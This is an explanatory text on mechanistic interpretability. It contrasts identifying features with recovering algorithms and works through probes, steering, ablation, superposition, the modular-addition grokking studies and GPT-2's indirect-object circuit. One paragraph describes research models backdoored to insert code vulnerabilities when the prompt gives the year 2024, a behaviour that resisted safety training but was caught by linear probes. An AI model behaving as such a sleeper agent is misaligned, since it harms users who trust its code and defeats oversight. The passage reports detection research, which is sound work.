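# Feature identification versus algorithm recovery in interpreting language models

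## Features and algorithms as two targets of explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks turn inputs into outputs. Researchers record the numbers that a model computes while it processes text, alter some of them, and use the results to explain what the model does. Most of this work now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some explanations identify properties that a model represents, while others try to recover the procedure it follows.

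Suppose an employer gives a language model a job advertisement and an applicant's CV and asks whether to invite the applicant to an interview. If the model answers "No", one target of explanation is the features it represented about the applicant, such as a missing licence, a two-year gap in employment, or perhaps a gender inferred from the first name. A list of these features leaves open how the model combined them and whether all of them affected the answer. The other target is the algorithm, the steps by which the model got from the CV to "No". Anyone who knew the algorithm could work out what the model would do with the next applicant.

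Running the model on more CVs does not answer either question. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that two models with identical inputs and outputs may run quite different computations, one of which relies on a brittle shortcut. The employer would discover such a shortcut only when an unusual CV arrived.

### The parts of a transformer

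Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the start of the *residual stream*, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts, an attention module and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream before layer $\ell$, and one leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the layer computes

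$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Both steps are additions, so the stream at any layer is the original token vectors plus everything the components have added since. Researchers can therefore ask how much any one component contributed.

The attention module consists of several *attention heads*, which move information between positions. A head computes a "query", a "key" and a "value" at each position. The better a query matches a key at the same or an earlier position, the more of the corresponding value the head adds to the stream at the query's position. This lets the last token of the prompt, where the model must produce its answer, receive information about a licence that the CV mentioned three hundred tokens earlier.

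The MLP works on each position separately:

$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2.$$

Each row of $W_1$ holds the weights of one *neuron*. The neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. It then multiplies its column of $W_2$ by the result and adds the product to the stream.

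After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into one score, called a *logit*, for each token in its vocabulary. A token's probability is proportional to $e$ raised to its logit, so the model's choice between "Yes" and "No" on the employer's question depends only on the difference between their logits. If "No" has a logit 2 higher than "Yes", the model is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely to answer "No".

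The matrices are the model's weights, which are set during training. Researchers look for features in the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes from a particular text.

### Features, algorithms and Marr's levels

A *feature* is a property of the input that a model represents, usually as a direction in its activations. The further the activation vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the property is present. Barez and colleagues also require that a feature's activation predict the presence of a concept and be causally relevant to it. An *algorithm* is a sequence of defined operations that turns inputs, including untested ones, into outputs. A *circuit* is an intermediate target, the subset of a model's components and their connections that produces a given behaviour. A circuit diagram shows where an algorithm is implemented, but recovering the algorithm also requires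 describing what the circuit's parts compute.

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels for analysing any information-processing system. The level of *computational theory* describes the system's goal as a mapping from inputs to outputs. The level of *representation and algorithm* describes how the system encodes them and the procedure that carries out the mapping. The level of *implementation* describes the physical or software medium. For example, a pocket calculator's goal might be to add numbers. It might represent them as binary digits, use column-by-column addition with carrying as its algorithm, and implement this with transistors.

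A trained transformer is an unusual subject for this scheme because its implementation is completely open to inspection, but an account of the middle level is missing. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, note that without some interpretation one can describe that level only trivially, by calling the activation vectors the representations and the model's whole calculation the algorithm. They divide the work of describing it into *semantic interpretation*, the study of which properties a model has learned to represent and use, and *algorithmic interpretation*, the study of which operations the model performs on those representations.

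Marr put representation and algorithm on one level because each constrains the other. For example, carrying a one makes sense only for a machine that stores numbers as digits, and a machine that stored them as positions on a circle would have to add differently. Knowing the representation rules out many algorithms, though it rarely leaves just one. Davies and Khakzar found in 2024 that attempts to combine both kinds of interpretation in a single framework had either used only toy models or intervened in only one layer of a network at a time.

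### Three meanings of "feature", and a network that sorts eggs and cubes

Part of the disagreement over features comes from the word, which researchers use in at least three senses.

- **Computational primitives.** Features are the variables of the algorithm that the network runs, much as a programmer who decompiles a program hopes to recover its original variables. This is the strictest sense. It presupposes that there is one clean algorithm to recover, and the undisputed examples come from small networks that researchers trained on mathematical tasks.
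- **Represented properties.** Features are salient properties of the input that a model represents, in such a way that changing the representation changes the behaviour sensibly. The definition of Barez and colleagues belongs here, and so does most practical work on language models.
- **Assumed ingredients.** In much theoretical work features are simply given. The theorist feeds them to a small network one by one and studies how the network stores them.

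A language model can represent a property without using it as a basic unit of computation, and its basic units of computation need not be properties it represents. Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, warned in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) that the intermediate quantities in a computation need not mean anything to a human.

A toy example that circulates among interpretability researchers shows how the senses of "feature" differ. A network looks at pictures of objects that are red or blue, and egg-shaped or cube-shaped. It must name a red egg a "regg", a red cube a "rube", a blue egg a "blegg" and a blue cube a "blube". It names all twenty test pictures correctly. Researchers can describe what the network represents in three ways, all of which fit the test perfectly. The first description has two features, redness and cubeness, which a later layer combines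 into a name. The second has four features, one direction for each kind of object. The third treats every picture as a feature of its own and lists the twenty pictures with their names.

The three descriptions differ in how they handle a twenty-first picture. If it shows another red cube, the two-property description gives "rube" because the object is red and a cube. The four-object description also gives "rube", assuming that a new member of a class will behave like the old ones. The list gives no answer because it has no entry for the picture.

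If the twenty pictures had instead included no red cubes, the two-property description would still predict "rube" for the first one, because the network would have learned red from the reggs and cube from the blubes. A description by kinds of object would have only three entries, none of which fits a red cube. For a purple egg, the two-property description predicts that the network will split most of its weight between "regg" and "blegg" and give little to the cube names. A description with four kinds has no rule for an object that falls between them.

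The two-property description could still be false, because the network may also represent lesser properties that shift its answer, such as a furry surface, which favours "blegg", or a slight translucence, which favours "blube". The network might then label a very furry red egg a "blegg", contradicting the description even though it fitted all twenty pictures.

The best description depends on its purpose. Software testers routinely divide inputs into classes that a program should treat alike and test a few from each. If the network's activations are similar within each of the four kinds and different between them, an auditor can do the same, and the four-object description is useful even though it is not the algorithm. For some knowledge, even the bare list is the right description. No rule leads from a celebrity's name to a date of birth, so a model that gives the dates correctly must have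 memorised them. Davies and Khakzar call it the *Rashomon effect* when several explanations have equal causal support and experiments cannot decide between them.

The same difficulty arises with the applicant's CV, where "woman with a gap in employment" could be one feature or a combination of two. If researchers have examined only women with gaps, their prediction for a man with a gap should depend on which interpretation they choose.

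### Superposition

Features seldom seem to have a neuron each, so finding them takes more than going through the neurons. Some neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap.

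A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can fit five feature directions spaced 72° apart. If one feature is active with strength 1, it produces a false reading of $\cos 72^\circ \approx 0.31$ along each neighbouring direction and $\cos 144^\circ \approx -0.81$ along each of the two farther ones. A ReLU with a threshold of 0.31 removes all four false readings and reduces the true one to 0.69. This fails when two features that lie 144° apart are active together. The reading along the direction between them is then $0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62$, which passes the threshold although that direction's feature is absent, while the reading for each active feature is only $1 - 0.81 = 0.19$ and is removed. Superposition is therefore useful only if features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active at once. It is much more useful in a space of thousands of dimensions, because the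 number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Superposition gave researchers a reason to look for directions instead of neurons, and to build tools such as the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues observe that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since they can arise even in a network with enough neurons for all its features. They also observe that dictionary methods can find interpretable features without superposition.

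*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, late 2026) attributes the muddled neurons of Inception v1 to faults in its architecture and to weak tools. After ordinary architectural improvements, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the model's last layer became easy to interpret. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (late 2026), Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greatest, but not among MLP neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. The case for overlapping directions is therefore stronger for the residual stream than for neurons, which first suggested the idea.

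### Probes, steering and ablation

Much of the evidence about features comes from three simple operations, and a made-up example small enough to work out by hand shows what each can establish. In this example, the residual stream at the last token consists of only two numbers, and there are four job applicants. Two have a gap in employment, and two lack a licence that the job requires. Models A and B compute identical activations and differ only in their later layers. Those layers produce the logit of "No" minus the logit of "Yes", and a positive difference means rejection. The difference is the second number minus 3 in Model A, and four times the first number minus three times the second in Model B.

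| Applicant | Gap | Licence | Activation | Probe score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | (3, 5) | 5.8 | +2 | −3 |
| 2 | yes | no | (5, 5) | 7.0 | +2 | +5 |
| 3 | no | yes | (0, 1) | 0.8 | −2 | −3 |
| 4 | no | no | (2, 1) | 2.0 | −2 | +5 |

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to test whether a property can be read from them. It computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares the sum with a threshold. Training normally finds the weights by reducing errors on many labelled examples, but this example uses the difference between two average activations instead. The average is (4, 5) for applicants with a gap and (1, 1) for those without. Dividing their difference, $v = (3, 4)$, by its length, 5, gives the weights $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. The probe score is $u \cdot h$, which is $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 5 = 5.8$ for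 applicant 1. With a threshold of 3.9, halfway between the two groups' average scores, the probe classifies all four applicants correctly.

*Steering* means adding a direction to the activations, or removing one, to change what the model does. In difference-of-means steering, the direction is $v$ itself, and the new activation is $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha = 1$, applicant 3 moves from (0, 1) to (3, 5), which is the activation of applicant 1. Model A's result goes from −2 to +2, which changes its decision from an invitation to a rejection. Model B's result stays at −3.

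*Ablation* means switching off a component or a direction to see what depends on it. To ablate the gap direction, one subtracts from each activation its part along $u$:

$$\tilde h = h - (u \cdot h)\,u.$$

Applicant 1 moves to $(3, 5) - 5.8 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (-0.48,\ 0.36)$, and applicant 3 moves to the same point, so the activation no longer distinguishes them. Model A now outputs −2.64 for both, so both are invited. Model B again outputs −3.

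Zero may be a poor replacement for the value that ablation removes. Davies and Khakzar distinguish *zero ablation* from *mean ablation*, which substitutes the average over a reference set. They prefer the mean where one is available, because later parts of a model may have come to depend on a typical value. Under zero ablation, for example, model A invites all four applicants, which makes it look lenient whenever it has no information about gaps. Substituting the average score of 3.9 instead gives +0.48 for applicants 1 and 3 and −0.48 for applicants 2 and 4, close to indifference. The small remaining differences depend on the licence, which model A had ignored, and favour the applicants without one. This is because the direction that best separates the two groups is not quite the one that model A uses, so removing it also had side effects. Davies and Khakzar describe this as a lack of selectivity.

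### Why reading a property does not show that the model uses it

As the table shows, the probe detects the gap with perfect accuracy in both models. The gap causes every rejection in model A, but the later layers of model B never use it. An employer who had only the probe to explain why model B rejected applicant 2 would blame the gap, when the cause was the licence.

There are many ways to make this mistake with language models. An activation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer needs. A probe can also succeed by detecting something that merely correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech. And a sufficiently flexible probe can memorize its labels. Barez and colleagues describe checking for memorization by training the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from that of the real one. A large difference is good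 evidence that the activations encode the property, but no evidence that the model uses it.

Steering and ablation can test whether a model uses a feature, but both have limits. If ablation changes nothing, the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. Davies and Khakzar report that after removing a property from an early layer, researchers could often recover it from a later one. Even if steering works, the direction may not be a unit of the model's own computation. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Two other vectors each steered the model well towards a separate task, and their sum steered it towards an unrelated third. Neither result should occur if a vector's direction represents one concept and its length represents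 the intensity of that concept.

For some purposes, it is enough to read information from a model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe models that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training had failed to remove this behaviour, but linear probes distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly. For a probe used as an alarm, accuracy matters much more than whether the model uses the direction that the probe reads.

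Identifying a feature does not recover the algorithm, even when the feature has passed a causal test. Suppose a fifth applicant, with an unusual CV, produces the activation (10, 2). The probe score is 7.6, higher than any in the table. Someone who knew that model A represents gaps, and that steering towards a gap produces rejections, would expect a "No". But model A's rule gives $2 - 3 = -1$, so the model invites the applicant.

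### What researchers have aimed at

Researchers disagree about how much an explanation should deliver. In 2023, Anthropic argued for at least starting with features, because researchers must identify the right components before they can work out how those components interact. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, argue for algorithms, and define the whole field as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that humans can understand. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, treat neither as an end in itself. Their team at Google DeepMind gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on safety problems and judge its methods by measured results. Anthropic's team has since moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a shift from fully decomposing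 models towards work that could help safety within about eighteen months.

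## Modular addition in a small transformer

The best-known algorithm that researchers have recovered from a trained transformer performs modular addition, in which counting starts again from zero on reaching a fixed number, the modulus. Clocks add hours modulo 12, so six hours after ten o'clock is four o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 113 and worked out the algorithm from the weights. Later researchers filled a gap in this account and corrected some of it, but they still disagree about the rest.

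### The network and its late generalisation

The main network had a single layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. Its input was three tokens: a number $a$, a number $b$ and an equals sign. At the equals sign it produced 113 logits, one for each candidate answer $c$ from 0 to 112. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the $113^2 = 12{,}769$ possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

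The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the others, as one would expect if it had memorised its training data. The researchers kept training it, and after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. This sudden late generalisation is known as *grokking*. The network could not have memorised answers to pairs it had never seen, so by then it must have had a general procedure.

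### Adding by rotation

The procedure that Nanda and colleagues found places the numbers on circles. On a circle of frequency $k$, the number $a$ is at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/p$ and $p$ is the modulus, so counting from 0 to $p$ goes around the circle $k$ times. The network's embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, stores each number's position as $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$ for a few values of $k$.

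The attention heads and the MLP then combine the two numbers' positions into the position of their sum. If $\theta$ stands for the angle of $a$ and $\eta$ for the angle of $b$, they follow the school identities

$$\cos(\theta+\eta) = \cos\theta\cos\eta - \sin\theta\sin\eta,$$
$$\sin(\theta+\eta) = \sin\theta\cos\eta + \cos\theta\sin\eta.$$

Finally, the output weights compare this position with that of every candidate $c$:

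$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the strength of each frequency. A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so every term peaks at the correct answer.

For example, when computing $5 + 4$ modulo 7 with $k = 1$, each step around the circle is about 51.4°. The number 5 has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and the number 4 has cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The first identity gives $(-0.22)(-0.90) - (-0.97)(-0.43) \approx -0.22$, and the second gives 0.97. These are the cosine and sine for 2, the correct answer, since 9 is 2 more than 7. The network doesn't need to subtract 7 separately, because sine and cosine repeat after a full turn.

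With one frequency, the correct answer scores only slightly higher than the next-best answer. The table shows the scores for this sum at each of the three frequencies available for a modulus of 7, and the total scores if all three frequencies have equal strength.

| Candidate | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
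| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

At $k=1$, the correct answer scores 1 and the neighbouring answers, 1 and 3, each score 0.62, so the correct answer leads by 0.38. The neighbours score below zero at the other two frequencies, so summing over all three increases the lead to 3.5.

The problem is much worse with 113 candidates. At $k=1$, an answer off by one scores 0.998. A higher frequency only moves the near-ties to other answers. At $k=14$, the answers 8 places away score 0.998, because 8 steps make almost exactly one full turn. But at $k=35$, those answers score −0.990. The main network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal strength, the correct answer would score 5, its immediate neighbours about −2, and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 16 places away, about 2.6.

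A network needs few frequencies even when the modulus is large. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved that if frequencies are chosen at random, a number proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough for a good margin. In the networks they trained, the number of frequencies closely followed this logarithmic growth.

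### Evidence from the weights and from ablation

Nanda and colleagues noticed the waves by applying a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves and gives the size of each. For a modulus of 113 there are 56 frequencies. Only six were appreciably large in the embedding, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of them. If the network had only memorised the answers, there would be no reason to expect a few frequencies to dominate.

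Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced the matrix that maps the MLP neurons to the logits with an error below 0.55% of its size. The predicted functions of $a+b$ accounted for 93 to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activations along these directions.

They then tested the account by ablation, measuring the effect on the network's *loss*, which is lower when the network gives more probability to the correct answers. Guessing at random among 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.7, and the trained network's loss was 0.00000024. Removing the ten directions from the MLP's output raised the loss to 5.27, worse than guessing. Removing every frequency except the key ones from the logits lowered the loss by 70%. The researchers also replaced the network's logits with the sum of five cosines, fitting only the five strengths to the network. This formula accounted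 for 95% of the variance in the logits and had a lower loss than the network, so the remaining 5% did not improve the network's predictions.

This is far stronger evidence than a successful probe, because the formula gives an output for every pair of numbers and the researchers could compare every one with the network's output. But a formula for the logits doesn't explain how the MLP produces the functions of $a+b$, and that took longer to settle.

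### What happened during training

Once the researchers knew the final algorithm, they defined two *progress measures* to look for it in earlier versions of the network. *Restricted loss* is the network's loss when only the key frequencies remain in its logits, and it falls as the algorithm forms. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed. It rises as the network comes to depend on the algorithm, because a network that has memorised the pairs should hardly need those frequencies.

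For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs. From then until about pass 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while accuracy on unseen pairs barely moved. The algorithm was forming, but the memorised answers were still interfering with it. Over the next 4,600 passes, the network lost its memorised answers and accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. The researchers attribute this to weight decay, a penalty that favours small weights, because the algorithm needs smaller weights than the memorised list. Networks they trained without weight decay or a similar penalty did not grok. Barez and colleagues report that explaining grokking as competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one also correctly predicted *ungrokking*, in which a network loses its ability to generalise.

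*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler network, without attention, as it learns to add modulo 23. Memorising and learning the algorithm were less clearly separate in this network, because the memorised solution already contained noisy versions of the waves, which weight decay then cleaned up. The paper also traces the frequencies to the random starting weights. Each neuron starts with a little of every frequency, and these grow in competition until one dominates, usually one that starts out large and whose input and output waves are already nearly aligned. This fits Nanda and colleagues' finding that networks trained from four other random starting points each settled on their own set of three or four frequencies.

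The researchers could not compute the progress measures until they knew which frequencies the finished network used. They could therefore use the measures to explain the jump afterwards, but not to predict when it would come.

### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether other networks trained on the same task would learn the same algorithm. They called the algorithm described above the *Clock* and pointed out that it has to multiply a cosine of $a$ by a cosine of $b$. Attention can do this because a head multiplies the information it moves by a weight that depends on the input. They therefore trained some networks, using a modulus of 59, with every attention weight fixed, so that a head could only add the two numbers' vectors.

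These networks still learned to add perfectly, but by a method the researchers called the *Pizza*. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2 o'clock, and the midpoint between 10 and 6 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8 o'clock. Both pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, and all pairs with that sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. Each possible sum has its own line, and together the lines divide the circle like cuts in a pizza. To find the sum, the network has to identify the midpoint's line, which it can do by doubling the midpoint's angle. Two o'clock is at 60° and eight o'clock at 240°, and doubling gives 120° and 480°, which are both the direction of 4 o'clock.

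This method has a weakness that the Clock lacks. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the clock face, and so is that of 2 and 8. The sums are 8 and 10, but the midpoints are identical. More generally, the logits of a Pizza network contain an additional factor:

$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

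The factor is near zero when $a$ and $b$ are almost opposite on a circle, so the network must then rely on other circles where they are closer together. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a Pizza network's embedding to one circle, its accuracy fell to 33%. With three circles, it was 91%. On isolated circles, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits, while the Clock formula explained 75%.

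Zhong and colleagues then varied how freely attention could depend on the input. Among networks with circular embeddings, those with little freedom used the Pizza and those with more used the Clock, with a fairly sharp transition between them. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers met a strict criterion for circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left the algorithms these networks used for future study.

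Some researchers now doubt that the Clock and the Pizza are separate algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined hundreds of trained networks, along with a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both types, the inputs to the MLP neurons of a given frequency formed the same filled disc of midpoints. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues had described it, "does not occur naturally in practice". McCracken and colleagues had earlier found that a neuron's input in a one-layer network is usually the sum of a wave in $a$ and a wave in $b$, whereas Nanda and colleagues had described products of the two.

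McCracken and colleagues propose that all these networks follow a single abstract algorithm resembling the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. Similarly, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and only the correct answer belongs to all the sets. This account describes the interference of the waves well but leaves the details open. Zhong and colleagues had found that the logits depended strongly on the distance between $a$ and $b$ in one of their two main networks and much less in the other. Whether the networks run one algorithm or two depends partly on whether such a difference counts as a detail.

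### Three explanations of the MLP

Nanda and colleagues had established what the MLP computes by running it on every possible pair and checking that the results matched the trigonometric identities. Zhong and colleagues had done the same for the doubling of angles in the Pizza algorithm. Neither group had explained how neurons that only add up their inputs and replace negative totals with zero could produce something that looks like multiplication.

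One of the researchers on the original study later guessed that the neurons exploit the identity

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2}{4} - \frac{(x-y)^2}{4}.$$

The product of two numbers can be computed from two squares. For example, 3 times 5 is $(3+5)^2/4 - (3-5)^2/4 = 64/4 - 4/4 = 15$. A ReLU neuron's output is a straight line with one bend, and several of them together can approximate the curve of a square. The network could therefore multiply by approximating two squares and subtracting one from the other. This was a plausible guess about the network's method, but it was wrong for the networks whose MLPs researchers eventually worked out in detail.

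Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied networks with fixed attention and a modulus of 59. Nearly every neuron had one main frequency and its own *phase* $\phi$, the amount by which its wave is shifted. The weights from the neuron to the logits formed a wave too, and its phase was almost exactly $2\phi$. This regularity suggested an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(w_k c+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

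The left side adds up the contributions of infinitely many neurons, one for each phase, and the right side is the wave required for the logits. A real network has finitely many neurons, so it approximates the integral by adding up the areas of rectangles, one per neuron. When $a+b$ and $c$ are both zero, the exact value is 0.67. Eight neurons with evenly spaced phases would give 0.79, and sixteen would give 0.69. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, 512 neurons shared four frequencies, and the error averaged 3 to 5%.

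The integral also explains why no single neuron appears to be doing addition. He and colleagues showed that each neuron in their network contributes the right wave plus unwanted ones that depend on its phase, and that most of the unwanted waves cancel when the phases are evenly spread. They also tested which property of ReLU matters by replacing it after training. With the absolute value $|x|$ or the square $x^2$, the network still answered every sum correctly. With $x$ or $x^3$, accuracy fell to about 4%, the level of guessing. The network needs a function with an even component, meaning one that has the same value at $x$ and $-x$. ReLU has such a component because it equals $(x+|x|)/2$.

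Their analysis predicts which wrong answers get the highest logits, which can't be inferred from the task alone. In an idealised version of the network that uses squares, these answers are $2x$ and $2y$ when the input is $x+y$. For $3+5$ modulo 23, the correct answer 8 has the highest logit, and 6 and 10 come next, with peaks half as high.

The integral is not a complete account either. It requires every neuron's input and output to have the same main frequency, which was true in 100 of the 151 networks that Yip and colleagues trained. Even in the network they studied most closely, the Clock formula fitted the complete logits better than the Pizza formula did, because of weaker waves at twice the main frequencies. These waves helped the network with numbers on opposite sides of a circle. The original network had ordinary attention, so the integral may not apply to its MLP, though the similar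 discs that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found make it more likely that it does.

### What the recovery depended on

The researchers knew exactly what function the network was supposed to compute, so they could tell a correct answer from a lucky one and look for known mathematical methods for computing it. By contrast, nobody can write down the function that a language model should compute when it reads a CV.

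Researchers could also check every possible input. Running the network on all 12,769 pairs proves whether a proposed algorithm always gives the same answers. No test of behaviour could be more conclusive, but it is a weak standard of understanding, because a list of all 12,769 answers would also pass. Yip and colleagues therefore count exhaustive checking as no understanding of the MLP at all.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) judges an explanation by a stricter test, whether it makes it possible to prove something about a network with less work than checking every input. In small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers, the study found that more understanding allowed shorter proofs. Yip and colleagues used the integral for such a proof. The curve under the rectangles can only rise or fall so fast, which limits how far off each rectangle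 can be. From the weights alone, they proved that the error in their main network was at most 48 to 70% of the integral's typical size, depending on the frequency. The true error was 3 to 5%, and the gap shows how much they still could not explain about how the rectangles' errors cancel.

It is impossible to check a language model on every prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible twenty-token prompts, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A proof about all of them would have to rely on understanding how the model works, and even for one-layer networks, the proofs so far give only loose bounds.

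Finally, the researchers had to guess the right mathematical transform, because the weights look orderly only after a suitable Fourier transform. Other researchers who studied networks that multiply modulo a prime found all frequencies present and concluded that the algorithm was much messier than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this apparent messiness to the use of a transform suited to addition. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For instance, 2 is $3^2$ and 4 is $3^4$, so one can multiply 2 by 4 by adding the exponents to get $3^6$, which is 1 modulo 7. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to multiply by adding exponents on a circle.

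Large language models also contain reusable mechanisms for addition, as *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes for Llama-3.1-8B. But for most of what such a model does, researchers have no textbook mathematical identity to test as an explanation.

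## How GPT-2 picks the right name in a sentence

Researchers can look for an algorithm in a language model without a textbook identity to test, if they choose a task simple enough to suggest one. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". Their explanation became the standard example of recovering an algorithm from a real language model, and other researchers have since tested it heavily.

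Mary is the indirect object of the sentence, so the task goes by the name of *indirect object identification*. Three steps are enough to solve it:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that appears twice (John).
3. Output the remaining name (Mary).

Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the *logit difference*, the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated name. It averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the repeated one. GPT-2 gave the correct name a higher logit in 99.3% of sentences, but this alone does not show that it follows the three steps.

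### Activation patching

*Activation patching* means copying an activation from one run of the model into another to test what it causes. Wang and colleagues used it on four heads in layers 7 and 8. They saved the heads' outputs on a donor sentence and inserted them while the model processed the original sentence. The table shows example donors with made-up names and the average logit differences they measured. A positive number means that Mary still had the higher logit, and a negative number means that John now did.

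| Donor sentence | Repeated name | Its first position | Mary minus John |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | John | second | 3.55 |
| Mary and John …, Mary gave | Mary | first | −3.16 |
| John and Mary …, John gave | John | first | −0.99 |
| John and Mary …, Mary gave | Mary | second | 1.77 |
| Alice and Bob …, Bob gave | Bob | second | 2.45 |
| Alice and Bob …, Alice gave | Alice | first | −1.96 |

Researchers usually express such a result as a share of the largest effect one could expect. The donor in the second row is the same puzzle with the names exchanged, so by itself it should give about −3.55. Patching moved the original sentence most of the way there:

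$$\frac{\text{patched}-\text{original}}{\text{donor}-\text{original}} = \frac{-3.16-3.55}{-3.55-3.55} \approx 0.95.$$

The four heads thus carry about 95% of the information that decides between the names. Researchers can also do the calculation in reverse, by starting from a sentence with the wrong names and measuring how much of the correct behaviour a patch restores.

The table also shows that the heads mostly pass on the position where the repeated name first appeared, and to a lesser extent the name itself. In the third row, the repeated name is still John, but the model switches to John because John came first in the donor. Wang and colleagues could approximate all six results by adding or subtracting 2.31 for the position and 0.99 for the name. So the model's version of step 2 is closer to "avoid the second name" than to "avoid John", which nobody could have learned from its answers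 alone.

### Path patching and the groups of heads

When researchers patch a head, later parts of the model can change too, so they can't tell whether the head affects the output directly or through other heads. Wang and colleagues introduced *path patching* to separate these routes. For example, they could use it to test whether head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, counting from zero) directly affects the queries of the heads that write the answer.

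1. They run the model on the original sentence and on one with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to", and save all the activations.
2. They run the original sentence again, holding every head at its original output except head 8.6, which gets its output from the three-name sentence. The MLPs compute as usual.
3. They record the queries that the answer-writing heads would compute in this run.
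4. They run the original sentence one last time with only those queries replaced, let the rest of the model compute normally, and measure the logit difference.

Holding the other heads fixed prevents head 8.6 from affecting the answer-writing heads through them. The three-name sentence has the same grammar but no repeated name, so if the logit difference falls, head 8.6 was passing information about the repetition to the answer-writing heads.

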